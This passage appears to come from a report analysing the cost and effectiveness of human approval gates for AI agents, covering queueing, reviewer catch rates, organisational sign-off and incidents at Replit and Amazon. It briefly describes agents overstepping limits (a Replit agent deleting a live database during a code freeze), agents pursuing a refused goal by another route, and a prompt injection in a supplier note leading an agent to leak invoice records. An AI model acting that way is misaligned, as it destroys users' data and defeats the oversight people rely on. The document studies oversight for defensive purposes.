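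The rule uses averages, but a firm that one bad payment could bankrupt has reason to spend more than the average loss to prevent it. *L* should include only harm that would have been permanent without the gate, so a payment that the bank can recall counts for less. A gate may also be justified for reasons outside the calculation. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues that banks should match human review to the value at risk, the effect on customers, uncertainty and whether the action can be reversed. But he accepts that a checkpoint may have to stay for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene.

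### How much a gate slows the work

Review also limits how much a company can gain from a faster agent. Suppose it takes 15 minutes to process an invoice by hand, 3 of them for the final review. If an agent does the other 12 minutes of work ten times faster, the job takes 1.2 + 3 = 4.2 minutes, so it is about 3.6 times faster overall. In general, if review takes a share *h* of the original time and the rest becomes *s* times faster, the new time is *h + (1 − h)/s* of the old one, and the gain is:

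*1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)*

Here *h* is 0.2 and *s* is 10. The three minutes of review remain however large *s* becomes, so the gain cannot exceed 1/*h*, or 5.

This is Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl formulated in 1967 for computers that divide a task among several processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people working with AI, replacing *h* with the share of a task that is new enough to need human thought. The law gives an upper limit, and real gains tend to be lower. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compared the speed of teams of AI agents with that of a single agent and found gains below Amdahl's limit, even on tasks that divided cleanly. That experiment concerned coordination among agents, but human review adds similar overhead because reviewers are not always free when the agent finishes.

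The temptation to remove a gate grows as the agent gets faster. If the agent is twice as fast as a person, dropping the review would shorten the invoice job from 9 minutes to 6, making it 1.5 times as fast. If the agent is ten times as fast as a person, dropping the review would make the job 3.5 times as fast, and if it is a hundred times as fast, 26 times. These gains don't depend on the agent's error rate, so the temptation would grow even if the agent were no more reliable than before.

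Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) expect competition to push AI laboratories to automate the remaining human steps in AI research. Their paper, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, cites Anthropic's report that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If that waiting time stayed the same, even an infinitely fast Claude would shorten those sessions by only about a fifth. The 80% presumably includes time when the user is in a meeting or thinking about what to ask next, so it doesn't measure the delay caused by approval gates. Idle sessions also do little harm if one person is running several at once.

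The formula describes the time one job takes. A company may prefer to use a faster agent to take on more jobs, and its reviewers' hours then set the limit. Requests will back up before those hours are full, because they arrive unevenly and a clerk cannot use this morning's spare minutes to check this afternoon's invoices. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the average wait is proportional to *load/(1 − load)*, where load is the share of the reviewers' time the work takes up.

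Suppose one clerk has 160 working hours a month for checks that average three minutes. Requests arrive at random, and the length of the checks varies widely (exponentially, in the standard model). At 1,000 invoices a month, the clerk is busy 31% of the time and a request waits a little over a minute on average. At 3,000, the clerk is busy 94% of the time and the average wait is 45 minutes. At 3,168, those figures rise to 99% and about five hours. From 3,200 upwards, the backlog grows without limit. A company that triples its agent's output without hiring a second clerk could thus turn a barely noticeable delay into a common source of complaints. Longer waits also raise *r* in the cost condition, since *r* includes the cost of delay.

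Waiting times depend on the average length of the checks and on how much that length varies. Bartolucci and Vivo give an example in which a task takes an hour of human attention without AI and an average of 0.85 hours with it, including review and later repairs. Most of the AI-assisted tasks need only a half-hour check, but a few errors get past review and come back as long repair jobs, which delay everything behind them. In this example, the AI-assisted queue is slower until the workload reaches about 76% of what the staff could handle by hand.

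They also find that a rational reviewer, without being tired or lazy, checks less carefully as the queue grows, because each minute spent on one draft delays all the others. In one of their illustrations, riskier drafts become more common, the queue lengthens, and the reviewer raises the cutoff for passing a draft unread from an error risk of about 11% to 33%. These numbers come from a model, not from observed reviewers, but the mechanism suggests that a catch rate measured in a quiet month may not hold in a busy one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer in advance. If requests exceed it, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

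### Whether review is the bottleneck in practice

The most widely quoted figure on the cost of oversight comes from *Where AI agents pay off*, by the consulting firm McKinsey. It attributes 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service AI agent to human oversight. Tokens, the units of text by which AI providers charge, account for 20 to 25%. McKinsey does not say how it calculated the figure or how many banks or agents it is based on. The percentages also exclude fixed costs such as cloud infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent.

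Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that the oversight is excessive. The cost condition compares the cost of a check with the losses it prevents, regardless of token prices. Oversight's share of the total also rises whenever AI gets cheaper. If a run costs $3 in human time and $1 in tokens, oversight is 75% of the total. If the price of tokens halves, that share becomes 86%, with the same people doing the same checks. Heavy oversight doesn't necessarily make an agent uneconomic, either. In McKinsey's illustration of opening a bank account, two to four teams of people oversee the agents, and the cost per customer still falls from about $50–150 to $10–30. McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20% of runs for this kind of onboarding, which is closer to exception review than to a gate on everything.

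Evidence on speed comes mostly from software development. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work independently, was associated with 180% more commits (saved changes to the code) and 50% more projects worked on, but only 30% more releases (finished versions of the software).

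The gap is what we would expect if people further down the line could not keep up, which is how Demirer and colleagues explain it. It is somewhat smaller than it looks, because the 180% includes the independent agents and the 30% does not. Without them the comparison is 140% against 30%. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 (below 1, more of one is of limited use without more of the other). With their formula and best-fit values, even unlimited output at one stage would raise output at the next by only about 59% if the human effort there stayed the same. They describe the model as highly stylised. They also assume that AI output is useless until somebody reviews it or review is no longer needed, so the model cannot be used to work out how much review is necessary.

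But a release requires much more than approval. Somebody has to decide what the product needs, make the parts work together and judge that it is ready. Some of the extra code may also not have been worth releasing. On the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, more new apps appeared, but their total use did not rise. The study therefore shows that something after the code is written limits output, and review is only one possible cause.

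*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied code review by following 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, and merging it makes them part of the product, so review before merging is an approval gate. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's total had grown by a factor of 3.1 but its pool of reviewers by only 1.5, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

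The delays that queueing theory predicts appeared. After the target was set, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with reviewer comments took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026.

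The company nevertheless met its target, mostly by letting more work skip human review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Late in the period, the company also began to let some changes through on AI review and automatic approval.

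It is hard to say what the company gave up. If lighter review had let through many more serious defects, developers would probably have had to undo more merged changes, yet the share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones declined slightly. That is consistent with most of the dropped reviews having failed the cost condition, or with the AI reviewers catching as much as people had. But He and colleagues warn that reversals miss many defects, including outages and code that will be hard to maintain later. A reviewer who approves without comment may also have read the change carefully. The study covers only one company, which was enthusiastic about AI, set no cap on what its developers could spend on it, and let them choose when to start using the tools.

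The case suggests that *h* in the speed limit is partly a management decision. Reviewers became a bottleneck, and the company chose to review less. To keep requiring a written human comment on the same share of changes as before, it would have needed many more reviewers or a slower rise in output.

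## How often human reviewers stop a harmful action

Records of ordinary work rarely show how often reviewers stop harmful actions, because nobody knows how many of the approved actions were harmful. To measure a catch rate, researchers have to plant actions they know are harmful and see whether reviewers stop them. Anthropic commissioned a large test of this kind and published the results in August 2026. Human reviewers did very badly, although some features of the test may have made them look worse than they would be at work.

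### Anthropic's test with 1,053 reviewers

Anthropic published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post announcing that an automated check would replace manual approval as the default in its programming agent. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

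The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
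| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, the sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. The table also shows that the testers added little to the software check. A company that required approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 using the check alone.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. But tiredness within the session explains only a small share of the misses. If all 1,053 testers had done as well as the early ones, they would have stopped about 179 commands and still missed about 874. Anthropic does not report how many testers saw the dangerous command late, or whether its timing was random. If people who click quickly got through more prompts, the 5% partly reflects their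 habits rather than the effect of seeing 50 prompts.

Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells Claude Code and used the study to justify the new default. The testers may also have been less careful than usual, since the code was not their own and a destructive command would not have harmed them. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care, so the bias could run in either direction. The study also tested only one kind of decision, whether to run a single command during a coding job.

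The comparison with the automated check is also incomplete, because Anthropic does not report how many harmless actions each side stopped in this test. A reviewer who rejected everything would have a catch rate of 100%. The 89% applies to clearly dangerous commands, but *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous requests, found that the check missed considerably more than Anthropic had earlier reported. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post that shares its title with Anthropic's, accepted that constant approval requests do not make people behave safely. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks that give the agent hidden instructions.

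### What approval rates add

Anthropic's usage data seem consistent with the experiment. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93% for permission prompt approvals.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, because most requests are harmless. If 1 action in 500 is harmful, a reviewer who caught every harmful action and rejected nothing else would approve 99.8% of requests, more than the 97% that Claude Code's users approve. The 3% that users reject could include every harmful action or none.

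The figure for plans is also hard to interpret. A user may reject a plan because it solves the wrong problem or because another method would be neater, and neither reason has much to do with safety. The 39% does suggest that users read a proposal and push back when they can understand it and it is still easy to change.

Developers describe themselves as more careful than the testers turned out to be. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. But 76.6% said they look harder when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Testers who were that careful should have caught far more than 13.6%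 of clearly dangerous commands, so either developers overrate their own care or the testers were less careful than developers are at work.

Some developers may treat the gate as a formality because they plan to check the finished work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 201 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Checking afterwards is reasonable for a file edit, but it doesn't help if the action deletes a database, because there is nothing left to review.

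The same survey offers little evidence that knowing the dangers makes people more careful. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. This may be because heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. But the 65 developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approval without close review than other developers did, for six of seven types of action.

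### Whether other experiments find the same

No independent team appears to have repeated Anthropic's experiment. The most similar studies found much higher catch rates, but they differ from the experiment in ways that probably matter.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action stopped, on average, 59.6% of those seven actions. Only 12% of these reviewers stopped the agent from calling the airport to confirm a flight, while 79% stopped it from announcing the trip publicly. Excluding the airport call, which many people would welcome, the average was about 68%.

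In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. The 20 volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt stopped 45% of the unsafe requests. Another 20, who saw the evidence behind each request, stopped 76%.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Harmful requests | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
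| Anthropic | 1,053 | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, linked evidence | 20 | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

Reviewers in the two smaller studies only reviewed requests, and one in every two or three requests was bad. Anthropic's testers were in the middle of a job and saw one bad request per session. Reviewers at most companies are in a position closer to that of Anthropic's testers, and they probably see harmful actions even less often. The 13.6% from Anthropic's test is therefore likely to be the better guide to a busy approval queue, while the higher figures show how often people can catch harmful actions when they expect them.

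Another experiment found even less vigilance, although it measured whether people noticed a problem rather than whether they stopped an action. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people complete simulated jobs with help from agents that an attacker had compromised. The participants were not reviewing actions at an approval gate. Only 8.6% noticed anything odd in the basic version, and 25% did when a warning interrupted their work. Technical professionals did no better than others.

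### Why reviewers miss harmful actions

People find rare targets harder to spot than common ones, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In baggage screening, for example, searchers miss a larger share of weapons when few bags contain one. An invoice clerk who has seen 400 good payments in a row has correctly learned that the next one is almost certainly good.

Approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate, makes this worse. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Attackers can exploit this fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points to work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them summaries that look harmless.

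A third cause is that the request may not contain the information needed to spot the problem, however attentive the reviewer is. *Shall We Approve?* describes an agent's request to delete old build files and recompile a program. The command is the same in a safe workspace and a dangerous one, but it runs a different tool in each. A reviewer who judges by the text alone must either approve both or block both.

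*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents damaging users' files. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some cases involved both). For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. The sample includes only cases where something went wrong, so it does not show how often review fails.

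Finally, people come to trust a system that is usually right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's proposals without enough checking. In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that it affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions do not prevent it. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) shows how this trust can build up in one sitting. Participants worked on cybersecurity policies with a chatbot that gave good advice on three tasks and then, without warning, bad advice on two. They did not easily recognise the change, especially when the subject was unfamiliar and the errors were subtle. Better AI may even make people worse at catching errors. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes earlier research on recruiting in which experienced recruiters benefited more from a lower-quality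 AI, apparently because a good one let them stop paying attention.

"Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and aircraft, describes why people find it hard to supervise automated systems. Designers automate a job because they think a machine does it better than a person, and then ask a person to make sure the machine is doing it properly. That person gets little practice at the job and has little to do most of the time, which makes faults harder to notice. If the machine decides faster or weighs more factors than a person can, the operator cannot check the decision itself, only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge's operators had instruments that showed the state of the plant, while a reviewer at an approval gate may have only the agent's description of the action it proposes.

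### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole describe this situation among human managers and their staff in "Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (1997). They distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over what happens. A manager who has formal authority but lacks the information will usually accept what a better-informed subordinate recommends, as long as their interests are reasonably close, and this gives the subordinate real authority.

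In their model, the manager makes an effort to find out which option is best and succeeds with probability *E*. If the manager fails, the subordinate, who is informed with probability *e*, recommends an option and the manager accepts it. Let *B* be what the best option is worth to the manager, and *α* the chance that the subordinate's preferred option is also the manager's. Before the cost of the effort, the manager can expect:

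*E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B*

The first term covers the cases where the manager really decides, and the second covers those where the subordinate does. A small increase in *E* brings a gain proportional to *(1 − e·α)·B*, so the manager gains less from looking into the matter when the subordinate is better informed and better aligned.

Suppose the invoice agent always has a proposal, so that *e* is 1, and 499 of its 500 proposals are what the company would want, so that *α* is 0.998. The gain from checking is then 1/500 of what it would be with no agent to rely on. A clerk who responds by checking 150 of 1,000 payments still has formal authority over all of them, but real authority over only those 150, because the agent decides the other 850 and the clerk signs them. The model somewhat underestimates the benefit of checking, because it treats a bad recommendation as worth nothing, while a fraudulent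 payment loses money. But under the model, a sensible reviewer has a reason to check less even when the queue is short.

Aghion and Tirole also found that a manager's ignorance has an advantage, because subordinates who expect their recommendations to stand have more reason to do the research. A company presumably doesn't get this benefit from an AI agent, which doesn't need that incentive to read the invoices.

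An example from Hossain and colleagues shows how a reviewer can pay attention and still have only formal authority. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and share only the totals with an outside auditor. A malicious instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into a report, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the action is allowed and the file name is unremarkable. Nothing in the request indicates that the report contains the records the user said not to share.

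Their experiment suggests that better information restores some of reviewers' real authority. Reviewers approved 55% of unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, 43% when they also saw the exact details of the action, and 33% when they saw the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. The rate fell to 24% when the screen showed the same facts but linked the relevant steps to their consequence. That last improvement is uncertain because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The facts came from a monitor that did not rely on the agent's own account. With more information, the median decision time also rose from 16 seconds to 33, and reviewers rejected slightly more of the harmless requests. Where the harm depended on a chain of several steps, they still approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either the log or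 the linked version.

### Whether the result carries over to payments, lending and medicine

A payments clerk has some advantages over Anthropic's testers. The clerk can compare the request with a purchase order or call the supplier instead of relying on the agent for the facts, and works for the company that loses the money. But the queue is just as repetitive, and bad payments are rare. If clerks did no better than the testers, the $2 check in the base example above would lose money, because it needs a catch rate of 20%. A check on payments to recently changed accounts needs only 2%, so it would be worthwhile even at the testers' late-session rate of 5%.

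Loan officers may learn only years later that a loan was bad, so they get little feedback on when to distrust the agent. Doctors can get independent information by examining the patient, but knowing that the stakes are high may not be enough to make them notice a harmful action. In the study by Li and colleagues, participants rated a simulated medical task as the most dangerous of the nine and noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it. Few of them worked in healthcare, so the result is weak evidence about doctors. There are still no field measurements of how often clerks, loan officers or doctors stop an AI agent's harmful actions.

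The closest substitute is research on government staff who work with algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require a person to oversee such systems. Drawing on evidence about police officers, judges and others, he concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. They are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they may override good advice or accept bad advice.

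Green also discusses an exception from child welfare. When a technical fault made a risk-scoring tool display wrong scores, the staff who screened calls about possible abuse were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. They had details of the case from other sources and could see that a score did not fit. A clerk with a purchase order in hand has the same advantage. This suggests that the testers' 13.6% is not a fixed human limit.

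### What a gate does besides catching errors

Defenders of approval gates can reply that the gates also serve to deter misuse. An employee who wants to use the invoice agent to pay a fake supplier has to consider that a colleague might check the payment. Even if the colleague caught only 13.6% of such payments, the chance of stopping at least one out of ten would be 77%, assuming each check were independent. That would discourage fraud spread over many payments more than a single large theft. None of the experiments above measured deterrence, and there is no obvious reason why it would affect an agent that makes an honest mistake.

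Gates also create a record. The Singapore Consensus observes that the major agent platforms have converged on designs that require an explicit, recorded decision. After a loss, the record can show what the agent proposed and what the clerk saw, even if the clerk missed the problem.

Responsibility is harder to assign. A signature shows who approved a payment, but Green argues that oversight policies can shift blame from the agency and the vendor to frontline staff who had little chance of preventing the failure. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a clerk with only formal authority should not bear the responsibility that goes with real authority. Green also thinks these policies create a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt a faulty system. He would require an agency to show evidence that its oversight works before relying on it.

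A more practical proposal is for companies to ask reviewers for fewer decisions and give them more information. *Oversight Has a Capacity* supports asking for fewer decisions with a model in which the safest policy sends people only some of the risky actions. The evidence from actual reviewers is mixed. Yan had 35 participants set their own rules in advance, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40% among people who reviewed everything. Part of the difference could be because the strictest participants had banned some actions outright and never saw them. But even counting those automatic blocks, this group stopped only about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with about 60% for people who reviewed everything.

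Fewer prompts do not by themselves make people review more carefully. Yan's test is less informative about fatigue, because nobody saw more than 18 prompts and the steepest fall Anthropic reported came after 50. The case for giving reviewers better information is stronger, given the results of Hossain and colleagues.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests changes to the reviewer's job as well, such as moving people between tasks before their attention fades and choosing reviewers with the expertise to judge the agent's work. It recommends that nobody review output if they benefit from approving it. For instance, a clerk whose bonus depends on paying suppliers on time has a reason to approve payments.

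## Why companies hold back authority and withdraw it after failures

Large companies may keep many of their approval gates even if reviewers stop as few harmful actions as Anthropic's test suggests. Several people have to agree to remove a gate, and a single incident can be enough to bring it back.

### How a proposal moves through a large company

Suppose the finance manager responsible for the invoice agent wants it to pay small bills from known suppliers without a clerk's approval. On the figures used earlier, this should be an easy case. The company spends $1,800 a month on 900 checks, and a clerk who catches half the bad payments prevents about $180 in losses. The manager, who is the business owner of the process, writes a proposal and sends it to security, legal, risk and internal audit. (Companies differ in the order and in who has the final say.)

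Security staff want to know what an agent's login can reach and what a forged email could make the agent do. These questions often start a conflict that Eric Brandwine of Amazon Security describes in *Amazon* (Bai, 2026), an interview report on an Italian technology site. People who use an agent want it to have broad permissions because that makes it more useful, while security teams want narrow ones. Brandwine concedes that the right answer depends on the person's role and the company's tolerance for risk, so the two sides have no formula for settling it.

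Lawyers look for contracts or rules that require a human decision. The risk department asks how large the worst loss could be and whose budget would cover it. Internal auditors don't usually approve projects, because they may later have to judge them independently. But if they warn that they will report the lack of a human signature as a weakness in the company's controls, the finance manager may well treat the warning as a refusal.

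Approval can take months even if nobody opposes the idea. Suppose each of the four departments needs two weeks, and half the time sends the proposal back with questions that take another two. If they work one after the other, the average wait is 12 weeks, and in that time the company loses about $4,500 on checks that cost more than they save. The wait grows if security asks for a change that legal then has to review, or if the supplier releases a new version of the model halfway through.

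Refusals add up in the same way. If four departments each approve 80% of proposals and decide independently, only 41% of proposals get past all four. The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made this calculation famous in "Implementation" (1973), their study of a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California. They counted 70 agreements that the programme needed, mostly among people who supported it. Even with a 99% chance of success at each, the chance of getting all 70 is just under half. Real departments are less independent, because they bargain with each other and a determined executive can persuade them all at once.

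A written rule on what agents may decide would save each department from starting its review from scratch, but most companies seem not to have one. Deloitte, the consulting firm, surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries for a report published in January 2026, and only 21% said their company had a mature system for governing agents. Deloitte recommends a joint group of IT, legal, compliance and business leaders. Such a group could replace four separate reviews with one meeting, although any member could still object. Deloitte sells this kind of advice, and its survey did not measure delay. Published figures on how long these sign-offs take seem to be scarce, so it is plausible that separate reviews slow companies down, but we don't know by how much.

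Some companies have yet to settle who decides what an agent can do. In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), Schmidt says that corporate customers keep asking this question. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, adds that large companies will have agents running across many suppliers' systems and that the industry has not fully worked out how to govern them together. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to name the people responsible for their agents. That makes accountability clearer, but those people also know in advance that they will have to explain a failure.

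### Who gets the blame

Economists have long made a similar argument about drug regulators. In "Free to Choose" (1980), Milton and Rose Friedman pointed out that when an official approves a drug that turns out to be dangerous, the victims are known and the newspapers will report it. People who die because the official delayed a lifesaving drug usually have no idea that it could have helped them. An official who wants to keep the job will therefore tend to delay, even if delay kills more people.

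In a 1973 study, Sam Peltzman, another economist, tried to measure the harm done by a 1962 US law that required companies to prove their drugs worked before selling them. He concluded that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and that patients had lost more than they gained. Other researchers have disputed how much of the fall the law caused.

The same asymmetry can keep an approval gate in place. Let *G* be what the company saves by removing the gate and *D* the extra loss it should then expect. The company gains if *G > D*. But a manager who would get more blame for a dollar lost than credit for a dollar saved will remove the gate only if:

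*G > k·D*

Here *k* is how many times more heavily the manager weighs the loss. For the small bills, *G* is $1,800 a month and *D* is $180, so a manager keeps the gate if *k* is above 10.

*k* will differ between departments. The finance manager, whose budget saves $1,800 a month, may have a low *k*. The head of security gets none of that saving but would have to explain a fraud, so their *k* could be enormous. If every department can refuse, the proposal has to satisfy the one with the highest *k*, so vetoes combined with uneven blame are worse than either alone.

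Failures are also easier to count than delays. According to NDTV's *Amazon Announces 90-Day Code Safety Reset Amid AI-Related Outages. Know Details*, which relays a Business Insider report on internal documents, Amazon estimated that it lost 6.3 million orders in one outage in March 2026. A company that takes three months to remove a useless approval gate has no such figure for what it lost by waiting.

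The argument is weaker for companies than for regulators, because companies can also punish delay. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) warned engineers that they risked being left behind if they did not make time to learn AI. Terkowitz also acknowledged that Amazon had sometimes measured how much AI its staff used, but called such measures deeply flawed. Engineers in that position might be blamed more for using agents too little than for trusting them too much, which would put *k* below 1.

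### When caution is reasonable

The Friedmans' argument assumes that the official's caution does more harm than it prevents, but often nobody knows whether it does. The $180 for the invoice agent depends on assumed figures, and a new agent might fail in a way those figures do not cover. A clerk who misreads an invoice usually makes one bad payment, but a faulty agent can repeat the error on every similar invoice overnight.

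Removing the gate saves the company a net $1,620 a month. If it also adds a risk of a $2 million incident, the company loses money on average when that risk is more than about 1 in 1,200 a month. A year without an incident would barely help the company judge whether the risk is that high, because the chance of such a year is about 99% if the true risk is 1 in 1,000 a month and 99.9% if it is 1 in 10,000.

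Companies also have a reason to wait that doesn't depend on disliking risk. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in a 1974 paper on environmental damage that a decision-maker who cares only about average outcomes should still sometimes postpone an irreversible step, because waiting keeps the choice open until more is known. This applies to a payment that the bank cannot recall. But it justifies a gate only while the company is learning something, which it won't do if the clerk keeps approving payments and nobody records how many were wrong.

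Research on drugs also suggests that the right amount of caution varies widely from case to case. Trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass. In "Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?" (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. They calculated that the best figure was 24 to 28% for pancreatic cancer, where patients have little to lose, but 1.2 to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The usual standard was therefore too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer. A company with one approval rule for all payments could make both mistakes.

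Companies have an advantage over drug regulators because they can reimpose an approval gate within hours. Since 2025, several have publicly done something similar.

### Replit and Amazon

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, which sells AI programming tools, deleted data from a customer's live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reported that the customer recovered the data by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to Tom's Hardware, he announced that Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on new software could not touch the live data. Replit also promised better backups and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

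Replit's changes mostly reduced what the agent could access, and none required a person to approve more of its actions. The planning mode is optional for customers. Replit sells the agent, so it had good reason to prefer a fix that would not slow the agent down.

Amazon's first publicised response involved more human review. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system, and a tool for tracking cloud spending went down in part of China. The Stack reports that AWS introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to live systems, but did not specify who counted as a peer or whether the rule covered access by agents. AWS attributed the failure to an engineer whose account had broader permissions than expected, and denied that the agent's autonomy was to blame. Last Week in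 AWS, a newsletter often critical of the company, noted that Amazon published two corrections of the Financial Times' reporting on its AI incidents within three weeks.

The second correction concerned a more widely reported restriction. After a run of outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's permission for AI-assisted changes, according to Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false, and told Fortune (2026) that these engineers did not need senior sign-off. Because the rule is disputed, it is not a safe example of a company restricting AI.

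There is better evidence for another restriction: documents obtained by Business Insider describe a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 systems that directly affect customers. NDTV reports that engineers had to get two people to review each change, record it in an internal approval tool and pass an automated check. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that internal documents obtained by CNBC likewise promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site.

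These documents may be consistent with Amazon's denial. As described, the reset applied to changes to critical systems whether a person or an AI wrote them, so Amazon could impose it and still truthfully deny making a special rule for engineers who use AI. Amazon says that only one of the outages involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal page, and Amazon responded by updating its guidance. As in December, the company's explanation included a mistake by a person. That explanation may be accurate, but it would also remind other engineers that they are held responsible for trusting an agent.

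Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, described the reset as temporary and promised "more durable solutions", some based on fixed rules and some on AI. The 90 days would have ended around June, and Amazon does not appear to have announced what followed. But that month Brandwine was arguing publicly against frequent human approval. Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d'humains pour surveiller certaines IA* reports that Amazon had come to prefer automated permission policies because of internal problems, including reviewers' fading attention and agents that responded to a bare refusal by trying to reach the same goal another way. This suggests that Amazon saw extra reviewers as a stopgap, though Brandwine works in a different part of the company from Treadwell, so it doesn't prove that the reset ended on time.

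### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI laboratories use their own agents, and several times in 2026 they withdrew authority from those agents. These pauses are useful evidence because the laboratories published more than most companies do about what they stopped and what they required before restarting. Some of the pauses affected training and testing, which most companies don't do.

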